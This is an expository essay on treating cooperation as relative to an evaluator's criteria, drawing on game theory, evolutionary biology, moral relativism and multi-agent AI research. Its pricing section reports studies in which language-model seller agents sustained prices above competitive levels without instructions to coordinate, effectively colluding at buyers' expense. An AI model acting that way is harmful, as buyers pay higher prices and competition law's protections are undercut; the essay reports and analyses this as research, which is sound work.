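# Defining cooperation relative to each agent's own criteria

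## What it means for cooperation to depend on who judges it

In everyday use, cooperation means working together or helping one another for some benefit. Biologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists often treat it as a feature of behaviour that is either present or absent. Another approach defines cooperation relative to whoever is judging, so an interaction counts as cooperative by a particular judge's standards. Two competent observers can then watch the same events and disagree about whether they were cooperative.

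In a farming village, Iris asks her neighbour Jonas for a day's help with her harvest, and he refuses. The previous autumn, Iris had accepted a day's help from another farmer, Paul, but stayed at home when Paul's harvest came. Two other villagers, Marta and Viktor, know all of this. Marta says Jonas failed to cooperate, because a neighbour needed help and he withheld it. Viktor says the refusal was justified, because people who take help and give none should expect to be turned down.

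Both views have counterparts in research on indirect reciprocity, which is cooperation that lasts because third parties help people they think well of. Marta judges anyone who gives help as good and anyone who refuses as bad, no matter who asked. *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013) describes this as the simplest rule in the field. Viktor also considers the standing of the person who asked. In *We both think you did wrong*, Krellner and Han (2023) explain that a community might want to judge as he does because, to deter cheating, people must find it acceptable to withhold help from cheaters.

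### The form of the claim

On the relative view, "cooperative" describes a relation between an interaction, an evaluator and a criterion. The evaluator is the agent judging the interaction, either a participant such as Jonas or an onlooker such as Marta. The criterion includes how the evaluator values outcomes, whose outcomes it counts, and what alternative course of events (the baseline) it compares with what happened. The question "Was it cooperative?" is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies the evaluator and the criterion.

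Many ordinary words work like this. Gilbert Harman's *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978) gives the example of "tall": George can be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall apart from any comparison class. Harman thought that "wrong" is relative to a set of moral demands in much the same way. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism*, "A is P" is short for "A is P in relation to C", and the claim is true or false only once C is specified.

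A definition of cooperation needs to specify the evaluator separately from the criterion, partly because a criterion may contain the word "me". Suppose Iris and Jonas each call a bargain cooperative when "it leaves me better off than no bargain". They use the same words but apply different criteria, because each considers their own outcome. Evaluators also differ in what they know, which the criterion alone does not specify.

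People usually don't say who is judging cooperation or by what criterion, and in research the experiment's designer often supplies both. In the tests of language-model agents in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), the designers sort the players' strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones beforehand, so the scores measure cooperation by the designers' criterion. In *Cooperation as a Black Box*, Nandi and Eliott (2025) warn readers against losing sight of such choices. They compare the behaviour of artificial agents to the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, because one observer sees cooperation where another sees agents merely coordinating their moves. They add that some observers go on to credit the agents with good morals when their designers had only trained them to maximise a shared score.

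In *Three Kinds of Relativism*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian raises a difficulty for accounts like this one. Einstein discovered that two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference, and physicists could easily add the frame to their statements. Boghossian argues that morality is different. Someone who says "slavery is wrong" condemns slavery, but someone who says "slavery is wrong relative to moral code M" only reports what follows from M, and people with opposed morals could both accept that report. The same problem arises in the village. If Viktor agrees that the refusal was uncooperative by Marta's criterion, it is hard to see what they disagree about.

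Marta and Viktor disagree partly about what to do. If Jonas needs help next week, Marta will stay at home and Viktor will turn up. Harman reports a similar suggestion from Charles Stevenson, who held that two people arguing about abortion may not differ in belief but certainly differ in attitude. The three-place relation is therefore enough to describe interactions, which is most of what a game theorist needs, but it misses part of what a person means when they say "uncooperative" as a reproach.

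### Why two verdicts can differ

Marta and Viktor have the same facts and reason correctly from them. They disagree because they apply different criteria.

If Marta instead shared Viktor's criterion but had never heard about Paul's harvest, she would still say that Jonas failed to cooperate. She would change her mind once somebody told her about the previous autumn, because she and Viktor agree on what cooperation is and differ only in the information they have.

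Or suppose that Viktor makes an exception for anyone who was ill, and knows that Iris spent the week of Paul's harvest in hospital. He forgets to connect the two and defends Jonas anyway. His verdict is mistaken by his own criterion, and a reminder should be enough to correct it.

Agents disagree about what cooperation is only when their criteria conflict. Harman uses much the same test for the thesis that conflicting moral judgements can both be right. Neither judgement may rest on a factual mistake, a failure to appreciate the facts or faulty reasoning, and borderline cases do not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) makes a related distinction. Everyone accepts that people with different evidence can be justified in different conclusions, but the contested claim is that their standards of justification also differ and that there is no rational basis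 for resolving the difference.

Outside invented villages, it is hard to tell whether two evaluators disagree because they have different criteria or different facts. They seldom have exactly the same facts, so each can suspect that the other is missing something. Philosophers face this problem with moral disagreement in general. According to the same encyclopedia entry, objectivists expect that at least one side in a typical dispute has made a factual or logical mistake, relativists expect many disputes to remain after every such mistake is corrected, and it is unclear what would count as a conclusive argument for either view. For cooperation, too, it seems best to leave open how many disagreements are about criteria. Krellner and Han, for instance, study onlookers who form their own opinions of who is good and who is bad, and who can therefore disagree about a refusal even when they all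 judge by the same rule.

### Being wrong by one's own criterion

A relative verdict can still be true or false. Temperature readings depend on a scale, so 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit can describe the same room, but a thermometer that shows 30 degrees Celsius in that room is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about moral codes. The members of a society can be wrong about what their code's fundamental standards imply, and some implications may go unnoticed by everyone. Viktor's mistake about the hospital is this kind of error. Jonas's refusal would have been unjustified by Viktor's criterion even if nobody in the village had known about the hospital.

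The relative view also does not make all criteria equally good. A criterion can contradict itself, require information that no evaluator could have, or work against the purpose for which people adopted it. Marta's rule is open to the last complaint. *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* traces how, under that rule, a person who refuses to help a bad recipient becomes bad, even in the eyes of people who would also have refused. Those who then refuse to help that person become bad in turn. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) describes a bad image under the rule as contagious. If Marta wants her judgements to keep decent neighbours helping each other, she has a reason to revise her criterion, even though it is her own.

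Some philosophers go further and argue that there are limits on which standards anyone could accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Wong holds that more than one morality can be true, but that any plausible one includes reciprocity, because most people are somewhat self-interested and every society needs some cooperation. David Copp argues that whether a moral code is justified depends on a society's basic needs, including the need to maintain its system of cooperation across generations. These arguments rely on needs that nearly everyone shares, so they have less force when the evaluator lacks those needs, as an artificial agent might.

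### Payoffs, games and reputation

Most of the vocabulary for stating criteria exactly comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent, judged by that agent's own preferences. If Jonas prefers an evening at home to an evening in Iris's field, the evening at home has the higher payoff for him. His payoffs can also reflect concern for others, so they can rise when Iris is relieved.

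In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting brings 1 instead of 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Only the order of the payoffs matters, which Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, writes as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector.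 In his version of the story that gave the game its name, two suspects get one year in prison each if both keep silent and three years each if both incriminate the other. If only one talks, the talker goes free and the other serves five years.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no agent can do better without another doing worse. Mutual defection, at 1 and 1, is not Pareto-optimal because both players would gain by moving to 3 and 3. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal, but the two lopsided outcomes are too, because any move away from 5 and 0 leaves the player who has 5 worse off. Two evaluators can agree on every payoff in the table, agree that waste is bad, and still disagree about whether a player who took 5 and left the other with 0 was cooperating.

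*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes the field's task as helping individuals find ways to improve their joint welfare, and calls this problem "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for any given situation and set of agents. That is fair for the step from payoffs of 1 and 1 to 3 and 3, which anyone who counts both players will call an improvement. It is less convincing for a choice among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. It also assumes that the set of agents is given, although evaluators may differ on who counts.

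Jonas's decision fits a simpler model, the donation game. A donor can give a recipient a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to the donor, where *b* is larger than *c*. Suppose a day's work has a cost of 1 to the helper and is worth 3 to the other person. If Jonas and Iris each have one chance to help the other and both do, each ends with 3 − 1 = 2. If neither helps, both get 0. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 3. Since 3 > 2 > 0 > −1, this is a prisoner's dilemma too.

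A donor who cares only about the day's work does best to refuse, unless somebody is watching. An agent's reputation is the opinion that others form from its past conduct and act on. Suppose that helping Iris would raise by *p* the probability that Jonas later receives a day's help worth 3. Helping leaves him better off if 3*p* is greater than 1, so *p* must exceed one third, or *c*/*b* in general. The value of *p* depends on who will judge him. He loses a day's help by refusing Iris if his next potential helper is Marta, but loses nothing if it is Viktor. If Marta tells a newcomer that Jonas is uncooperative, the newcomer learns her verdict but not the criterion behind it.

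### Agents without a common designer

A designer who builds every agent in a system can give them all the same criterion. But AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision, increasingly work in systems that no single designer built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes agents that have begun to work with agents acting for other people and organisations, often with only partial knowledge of one another's information and constraints. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) suggests that independent agents on the open internet may negotiate through improvised channels, with no common norms and no way to resolve disputes. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) predicts similar conditions inside buildings, where agents will represent parties whose interests partly conflict and nobody can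 assume a shared utility function, a single measure of what all the agents are trying to achieve.

Suppose a landlord's agent asks a tenant's agent to turn down the heating at peak hours, and the tenant's agent declines because the tenant is ill. An agent that counts only the building's energy bill will record a failure to cooperate, but one that also counts the tenant's health may not. If agents share only the resulting ratings, the tenant's agent can lose business with strangers who would not have judged the refusal a failure by their own criteria.

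In the village, Marta and Viktor could talk to find out whether they differed over facts or over criteria. Software agents can't do this as easily. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* lists among its failures that agents accept what their peers assert without independently checking it. Watching how a stranger behaves is not much safer, because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, such evidence builds up only over several interactions and an adversary can easily manipulate it.

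The payoffs are also uncertain. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) observe that it is not clear what AI models want, and that researchers cannot simply pay them as they pay human subjects. In their simulated environment, each copy of a model holds a balance of credits, pays 10 credits a round for upkeep and shuts down if the balance falls below zero. It is an open question whether a model values those credits. They add that different motives can produce the same helpful behaviour. A model that helps its copy out of concern for the group should keep helping when the copy's reward comes at the model's own expense, while one that helps because the copy shares its goals should stop once their interests diverge. Until their interests diverge, an evaluator that looks only at who gained will judge the two models alike.

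## Definitions of cooperation and the choices they leave open

An evaluator that looks only at who gained is applying one definition of cooperation, and researchers use several others. Some require everyone involved to gain, others require someone to give something up, and many philosophers care more about what the parties intended than about what they got. Most of these definitions are clear enough to build into a model, but the evaluator still has to decide whose gains count, how to compare them and over what period to measure them.

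### Gains for everyone involved

For Dafoe and colleagues, a problem of cooperation arises when agents could improve their joint welfare but face an obstacle to doing so. In one of their examples, a driver waiting for a parked car to leave blocks the drivers behind. The waiting driver would let them pass if they could credibly promise not to take the space, but they can't, so everybody waits.

The word "joint" leaves open whose welfare the evaluator should include. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish an individual perspective, concerned with achieving one agent's goals among others, from a planner's perspective, concerned with some notion of social welfare for a whole population. If Iris and Jonas bargain over a day's work, a friend advising Iris will ask whether she could have got more. The village council will ask how the bargain affected the village. To answer that, the council needs a welfare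 function, a rule for combining the villagers' payoffs.

Counting more people can also create cooperation where there was none. In a two-player game of pure conflict, whatever one player gains the other loses, so they have nothing to cooperate about. Dafoe and colleagues point out that adding a third player usually changes this, if only because two of the three can now cooperate against the other, who is unlikely to call it cooperation.

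Measuring joint gains requires comparing one agent's gain with another's. The *Concordia* tests avoid this comparison by labelling beforehand which strategies are cooperative. Each setting, such as haggling or collective action by workers, is filled with background players who follow familiar human patterns like naive altruism or stubbornness. The tested agent can reach its own goal only by finding mutual gains, and its score is the proportion of players who end up playing jointly cooperative strategies.

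This is a sensible way to run a contest, but evaluators could disagree about which actions to label cooperative. Striking workers may call holding out together cooperation, while their employer may use the same word for going back to work.

### A cost to the one who helps

In *Cooperation*, the philosopher Nida-Rümelin (2019) defines cooperation in terms of sacrifice. An action is dominated when another action would serve the agent better whatever the other players do. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is dominated. Nida-Rümelin defines a cooperative action as the choice of the dominated strategy in any interaction of the prisoner's dilemma type, and holds that this definition fits the most important uses of the word, if not all of them.

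An evaluator that knows the payoffs can apply this definition without knowing the agents' intentions, but it must decide whether the payoffs include how the agents feel about each other. Suppose the labour of a day's work in Iris's field alone lowers Jonas's payoff by 1, but he likes Iris, and her relief is worth 2 to him. Helping now leaves him 1 better off than staying at home, so it is no longer dominated and no longer counts as cooperation. If he disliked Iris and helped anyway, he would be cooperating. The evaluator can avoid this result by counting only days of labour, but then it replaces Jonas's payoffs with its own idea of what he should count.

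The definition also excludes cases in which nobody has to resist a temptation. In the stag hunt game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone. If one goes after the stag, the other does best to go too. Neither action is dominated, so two hunters who catch a stag together have not cooperated in Nida-Rümelin's sense, though most people would say that they had.

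Many biologists and social scientists also include a cost in the definition. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of how reputation supports helping, defines cooperation as paying the cost of help in the donation game. But not all biologists require a cost. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, define cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. They call it altruism if it lowers the actor's lifetime number of offspring, and mutual benefit if both individuals gain.

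They had a practical reason for allowing both. Some biologists had used "cooperation" only for behaviour that benefits both sides. Yet everyone in the field speaks of cooperative breeding, in which animals help to raise young that are not their own, and how far the helpers benefit is a major open question. A definition that required helpers to benefit, or required them to lose by helping, would assume the answer.

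The condition about natural selection excludes accidental benefits. An elephant's dung benefits the dung beetle that finds it, but West and colleagues do not count this as cooperation. They also imagine two species of bacteria that each feed on the other's waste. This is not cooperation unless one species evolves to produce more waste because a better-fed partner produces more in return. Watching the bacteria exchange waste would not show whether they were cooperating, because that depends on why the trait persists.

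West and colleagues measure benefits in offspring over a lifetime, which leaves the evaluator much less freedom than most definitions do and also settles a dispute over timing. Requejo-Martínez traces a long argument about reciprocal altruism (help that the recipient later returns) to a difference in time frames. Some biologists considered only the single act and called it a sacrifice, while others considered the helper's whole life and found a net benefit. He thinks either time frame is acceptable as long as the writer states it.

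Even so, the glossary in *Social semantics* describes cheaters as individuals who do not cooperate, or who cooperate "less than their fair share". Counting offspring cannot determine what share is fair. The approach is also harder to extend to people, who care about much besides offspring, and to software agents, which may have no offspring.

### More cooperative than whom?

Requejo-Martínez, in a review whose title compares the field's vocabulary to the tower of Babel, argues that no strategy is cooperative in itself. He calls one strategy more cooperative than another when it is better for the recipient, so the label "cooperator" depends on which other strategies are present. Whether the strategy also benefits the agent who follows it is a separate question, about selfishness.

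To illustrate his formulas, suppose a generous villager gives up 2 so that a neighbour gains 5, and a modest villager gives up 1 so that a neighbour gains 3. Each villager's payoff is what they gain from the other's help minus what they give up to help. The row villager's payoff is listed first.

| | Other is generous | Other is modest |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Modest** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

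Since 4 > 3 > 2 > 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and the modest villager is the defector. But the modest villager also gives something up to help others. In a game between modest villagers and free-riders, who give nothing and accept whatever they are given, the payoffs are again ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Two modest villagers get 2 each and two free-riders get 0 each, while a free-rider who meets a modest villager gets 3 and leaves the villager with −1. The modest villager is the cooperator in this game, even though their behavior hasn't changed.

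A free-rider can also count as a cooperator. Requejo-Martínez compares free-riders with parasites, who give up some of their own payoff to take something from others. Suppose a parasite gives up 1 to take 3 from a neighbour. If the neighbour is a free-rider, the parasite gains 2 and the free-rider loses 3. Two parasites lose 1 each, and two free-riders get 0. This is a third prisoner's dilemma, in which the free-rider cooperates by doing nothing. Jonas, who spent the evening at home, would therefore count as a cooperator if his neighbours were thieves.

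Requejo-Martínez finds that the most cooperative and least selfish individual in a population faces a prisoner's dilemma with every partner, even if everyone in that population helps. He calls this the paradox of goodness.

This argument shows only that evaluators can differ over where to draw the line between cooperators and defectors. In the example, the amount each villager gives is a fact, and two evaluators could agree that the generous villager gives 5, the modest one 3 and the free-rider nothing. Similarly, people can agree on George's height and differ over whether he is tall. Requejo-Martínez adds a condition meant to be less relative, that a cooperative act must not reduce the recipient's fitness. But the evaluator then has to set a baseline by deciding what the recipient's fitness would otherwise have been.

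### Shared intentions and the observer's reading

Philosophers of action usually hold that cooperation requires more than benefits. Michael Bratman, in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), argued that people who cooperate in the full sense are committed to doing something together, respond to each other's intentions and actions, and are ready to help each other play their parts. Raimo Tuomela distinguished cooperation towards a goal that people hold as a group from cooperation in which each pursues a private goal and they adjust to one another. On views like these, two neighbours who try together to save a burning barn have cooperated even if it burns down, while two strangers whose errands happen to help each other have not.

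An evaluator who accepts such a definition has to judge what the agents intend, usually from what they do. Nandi and Eliott think that observers of artificial agents often get this wrong. In their example, robots harvesting a field seem to cooperate because they all contribute to the same job. But each may be following a preset path designed to avoid overlap, without adapting to the others or changing its plan for the sake of a common goal. Nandi and Eliott call this coordination rather than cooperation.

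The research literature offers little help in defining cooperation, because researchers use the term differently. Some call agents cooperative because they share information, others because they maximise the same reward. One framework defines cooperation as coordination between agents who are not opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, rule-following programs are said to cooperate if they choose the action called "cooperate".

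Nandi and Eliott support their case with examples and competing definitions, but they don't measure how often observers make mistakes. They also decline to define cooperation, which weakens their claim that observers misread what they see. If cooperation just means producing joint gains, the robots do cooperate, and an observer who says so is right. The observer's mistake is to infer a shared purpose from the smooth harvest and then rely on it.

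An evaluator can test for that second mistake. Suppose one robot breaks down halfway along its row. Robots on preset paths will finish their own rows and leave the rest of the broken robot's row standing. A group with anything like Bratman's readiness to help would cover for it. An evaluator who cares about shared intentions therefore learns more from disturbing the system than from watching it work. However, a designer could also have programmed the robots to cover for breakdowns without giving them any common purpose.

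### Defection against a coalition

Defection may be easier to define than cooperation. In one formal definition, a coalition is a group of agents following a plan that gives each member a strategy. A member defects by departing from the plan in a way that raises its own payoff and lowers the coalition's weighted average payoff, where nonnegative weights set how much each member's payoff counts. Cooperation then means keeping to the plan when at least one member could have defected.

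Several sensible results follow. If all members have the same payoffs, nobody can defect, because whatever raises one member's payoff raises everyone's. Nobody can defect when players divide a fixed total and count equally, because the average payoff never changes. A change that harms no one is never a defection. Nobody can defect from a Nash equilibrium, a plan that no player can gain by abandoning alone. For example, if two players in a prisoner's dilemma are both expected to defect, neither defects in this sense by doing so.

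Take the prisoner's dilemma with the plan that both players cooperate and get 3 each. The first player departs from the plan, so the payoffs become 5 and 0. With equal weights, the average goes from

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3

to

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5.

The first player has gained and the average has fallen, so this is a defection. Now give the first player a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3. The average under the plan is still 3, but after the departure it is

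0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5.

The average has risen, so the same move is not a defection. The classification changes when the first player's weight passes 0.6, since 0.6 × 5 = 3.

The payoffs themselves cannot determine the weights. A payoff represents one agent's preferences, including preferences between gambles. If Jonas is indifferent between a quiet evening and a coin toss that brings either a feast or a day of weeding, the evening lies halfway between the other two on his scale. But his choices don't determine where the scale's zero is or how large its units are. His payoffs would represent exactly the same preferences if they were all multiplied by 2, or if 10 were added to each.

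Whether the departure counts as a defection depends on the units of the players' payoffs but not on their zero points. Adding 10 to the first player's payoffs raises the average by 5 under both the plan and the departure, so the comparison stays the same. Doubling that player's original payoffs gives 6 and 3 under the plan and 10 and 0 under the departure. With equal weights, the departure now raises the average from 4.5 to 5, so it no longer counts as a defection, even though neither player's preferences have changed. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone decides how a unit of one player's payoff compares with a unit of the other's.

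An evaluator could convert both scales to money. If Iris leaves potatoes at Jonas's door and takes some of his milk, and the nearby market sells both, the evaluator can use the prices to check whether she took more than she gave. Without a market, Iris and Jonas would have to agree on a rate. Even with prices, counting every coin equally assumes that a coin is worth the same to a rich person and a poor one. The evaluator could instead rescale each player's outcomes so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. But this is also a choice of weights, because it counts a player with a trivial stake as much as one who could lose a farm.

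The evaluator could instead drop the weights and object only to moves that lead to outcomes that aren't Pareto-optimal. This is enough to object to a player who hurts both sides out of spite, but not to judge the move from 3 and 3 to 5 and 0, since both outcomes are Pareto-optimal.

Two of the first people to play a prisoner's dilemma for money disagreed about what cooperation required. In 1950, Armen Alchian and John Williams played 100 rounds with payoffs that gave Williams twice as much as Alchian whenever both cooperated. Alchian thought Williams should let him defect now and then to even out their earnings, but Williams thought they should both cooperate every time, and he defected to get Alchian to cooperate again. Each could see his own defections as part of making the cooperation work.

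A defender of the coalition definition can fairly reply that it only has to settle what counts as defection once the weights are known. This reply fits the relative view well. But if members may choose the weights after they act, anyone can excuse a selfish move by saying it mattered more to them. The weights constrain behaviour only if the members agree on them beforehand or accept them from someone else.

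### Whom to count

The coalition definition also needs a list of members. Suppose two sellers offer the same good, which costs each of them 1 to make. Ten buyers each want one unit, which they value at 4, and each seller serves five of them. The sellers raise the price from 2 to 3.

| | Price 2 | Price 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each seller's profit** | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| **All buyers' gain (value minus price)** | 20 | 10 | −10 |
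| **Total** | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The sellers, the buyers and an onlooker can all accept every number in the table and still judge the outcome differently. The sellers, counting only their own gains, see successful cooperation. The buyers see two firms acting together at their expense. An onlooker who adds up everybody's gains sees 10 move from the buyers to the sellers and has no reason to call it either a gain or a loss.

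The onlooker's indifference depends on everyone still buying. Suppose there are two more buyers, who value the good at only 2.50. At a price of 2 they would buy, and each purchase would create a gain of 1.50, split between buyer and seller. At a price of 3 they would not buy, so the total gain would be 3 lower and the onlooker would have a reason to side with the buyers.

If one seller in the ten-buyer example cuts its price to 2.90, all ten buyers switch to that seller, who now earns 19 while the other earns nothing. The average for the two sellers falls from 10 to 9.50, so the price cut is a defection against their coalition. If the coalition also includes the buyers, with everyone weighted equally, the total stays at 30, so the average does not fall and there is no defection. The buyers, who now pay less, would probably consider the price cutter the only cooperative seller.

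Dafoe and colleagues recognise this problem and put "cooperation" in quotation marks when they discuss it. Students who share exam answers, reviewers who take money for a favourable report and firms that fix prices are all cooperating with someone, and most societies forbid it. Dafoe and colleagues still propose that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate will tend to make people better off. They argue, among other things, that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a secondary effect. In the sellers' market, that harm cancels the whole benefit. Their hypothesis is about how often this happens, so it does not follow from the definition and needs evidence about real markets and institutions.

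The question arises in practice with pricing software. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers of identical goods who repeatedly set prices, with the cheaper seller taking all the demand. Game theory predicts that a single round of such a market would produce a price close to cost, because each seller would want to undercut the other.

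The researchers first tested seven conventional learning algorithms in all 28 pairings, including each algorithm against itself. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 10 million periods per run. In 25 of the 28 pairings, prices ended close to cost. The clearest exception was UCB, which tries options that might be better than their results so far suggest. When two copies of UCB competed, the price stayed at 0.93 on a scale from 0 at cost to 1 at the highest price allowed. With a cost of 1 and a maximum of 4, that would be a price of about 3.79.

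The language-model sellers behaved differently depending on how the researchers connected them to the market. In one set-up, each model saw the raw record of recent prices, including its rival's, and named a single price every period. Two such sellers could keep prices well above the competitive level. In another set-up, each model received a summary of past results and its own earlier notes, and it set probabilities only every 25 periods, from which the program drew prices. Two of these sellers moved towards competitive prices. Their prompts did not tell them to coordinate on high prices.

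In runs that mixed different set-ups, one model sometimes held a high price while the other learned to sell just below it. The first then briefly cut its price to collect some sales before raising it again. This pattern could keep both models' prices above cost.

Whether these sellers were cooperating depends on the definition. The high prices are a joint gain if only the sellers count. Holding a high price also fits Nida-Rümelin's definition, because it is the dominated choice in a prisoner's dilemma. If each seller in the earlier example can choose either 3 or 2.90, each gets 10 when both choose 3 and 9.50 when both choose 2.90, while a lone undercutter gets 19 and leaves the other with nothing. It is much harder to see how the sellers could have shared an intention, since each copy of UCB learned only from its own profits.

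Researchers disagree on what to call the outcome. Bichler and colleagues avoid "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a specific meaning in competition law. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on language-model sellers as a study of "autonomous algorithmic collusion", meaning that algorithms set prices above the competitive level without being designed to collude. A court may need to know whether there was an agreement, but buyers pay the higher prices whether or not there was one.

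The simulated market is much simpler than a real one, so it cannot show how common such prices are. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) provides some evidence from real markets. It reports that petrol margins in Germany rose after both firms in a local two-firm market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that sellers will find it harder to keep prices high if they differ in patience, because the less patient seller has more reason to undercut. Someone who counts only the sellers would call this a breakdown of cooperation, although it would benefit the buyers.

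### Could one definition serve everyone?

Perhaps researchers should choose a definition and stick to it. West and colleagues warn that people who use one word for different things can argue without disagreeing, or think they agree when they don't. They offered a glossary as a remedy, which suits evolutionary biology fairly well because biologists can measure every benefit on the same scale.

Outside biology, one promising definition of cooperation is reaching an equilibrium that is better for everyone than some other equilibrium. This fits the stag hunt, where hunting stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both equilibria and both hunters prefer the stag. But a prisoner's dilemma played once has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, so the definition excludes the standard textbook example of cooperation, in which both players stay silent.

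The other definitions also conflict in harder cases. The table applies four of them, assuming in the fence case that Jonas and Iris could each do the other such a favour.

| | Everyone involved gains | Dominated action | Costly help | Shared intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jonas and Iris agree to swap a day's help, and do** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Jonas secretly mends Iris's fence and gets nothing back** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
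| **Two neighbours lift a fallen tree that blocks them both** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Two pricing programs hold a high price without an agreement** | Only if buyers don't count | Yes | Yes, to the rival | No |

The fallen tree is a stag hunt. Neither neighbour makes a net sacrifice, since each wants to lift if the other does. A definition that included all four rows would have to be very loose. *Taxonomy of Cooperation and Reciprocity* lists ten types of cooperation, including exchange, gifts, allegiance, hegemony and philanthropy, and finds many of them "barely related to each other". The only feature it finds in all ten is that they do some good, which is not enough to settle a dispute.

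Mathematicians have long had a similar choice of definitions when comparing the sizes of collections. There are fewer even numbers than whole numbers if "fewer" means that one collection is only part of the other, but equally many if being equal in size means that the two can be paired off one to one, as 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. Both definitions are exact and useful, and mathematicians state which one they are using. Researchers on cooperation could do the same, and could check that a definition that works well in one kind of game also fits another before relying on it there.

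People who share a definition can still reach different verdicts. If everyone adopted the coalition definition, the buyers and the sellers would still disagree about the seller who charges 2.90, because they would list different members. To agree, they would need the same members, weights and plan as well as the same definition.

A definition of cooperation can be uncertain in borderline cases and still exclude clear cases of non-cooperation. The parasite that spends 1 to take 3 from an unwilling neighbour fails all four tests in the last table. An evaluator would have to give the parasite a weight of at least 0.6 just to avoid classing its behaviour as defection, and the neighbour would question who got to choose that weight.

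## How an evaluator decides whether another agent was helped

The parasite took 3 from its neighbour only if the neighbour would otherwise have kept it. Any verdict that one agent helped or hindered another rests on two estimates: what the outcome was worth to the other agent, and what that agent would have had otherwise. If *v* is the value to Iris, the help she got from Jonas is

*v*(what happened) − *v*(baseline)

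and a negative result means that he hindered her. Her neighbours can watch her day but can't feel what it was worth to her, and nobody can watch the day that didn't happen. An evaluator has to work out both numbers, and two evaluators can differ on either.

### Three baselines for one harvest

Suppose Jonas works in Iris's field and she ends the day with 12 sacks of grain, each worth 1 to her. She would have had 10 without him, 14 if he had worked as he usually does, and 18 if he had done his best.

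| Baseline | Iris would have had | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jonas stays away** | 10 | +2 | Helped |
| **Jonas works as usual** | 14 | −2 | Hindered |
| **Jonas does his best** | 18 | −6 | Hindered |

Comparing the day with the same day without Jonas shows what difference he made. Iris needs to know this if she is deciding whether to invite him again and nobody else is available. If Paul would have come instead and brought the total to 15 sacks, then "without Jonas" means a day with Paul rather than an empty field, and Iris got 3 fewer sacks by inviting Jonas.

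Comparing Jonas's work that day with his usual work makes sense if Iris relied on the usual amount, for example by hiring a cart for 14 sacks. But this baseline sets a higher standard for generous people. Jonas, who usually adds 4 sacks, counts as hindering her by adding 2, while a neighbour who usually adds none would count as helping her by adding the same number.

The most demanding baseline, the helper's best, suits someone who owes another person their best efforts, as a doctor might. The most a helper can do is match this baseline, so an evaluator who used it for everything could rank people by how far they fell short but would never count anyone as helped.

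### What a selfish agent would have done

A baker who sells Iris a loaf leaves her better off than if there had been no baker. He would have sold it to her even if he cared only about money, so some evaluators will not want to call the sale cooperative.

In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) define cooperation against a selfish baseline, which is the outcome that a self-interested actor would have brought about in similar circumstances. They object that researchers often rely on knowing cooperation when they see it, and that existing formal definitions lead to confusion and wrong conclusions.

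Barnett and colleagues' measure applies to stochastic games, in which the agents' actions and chance together determine how the situation changes at each step. It takes the other agents' behaviour as given, which turns a game with many players into a planning problem for one. Standard methods can then compute what a selfish agent would have done. They applied the measure to several social dilemmas, in which individual and group interests conflict, and to simulations of predators and prey.

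In the harvest example, suppose a selfish Jonas would have stayed at home. The baseline is then 10, and he helped by 2. But if Iris pays by the sack, a selfish Jonas might have worked hard enough to bring her total to 15, in which case the real Jonas hindered her by 3. An evaluator who uses this baseline has to know what Jonas wants as well as what Iris wants. This is difficult when the agent being judged is an AI model, because, as Perrault and Wilder observed, it is unclear what AI models want.

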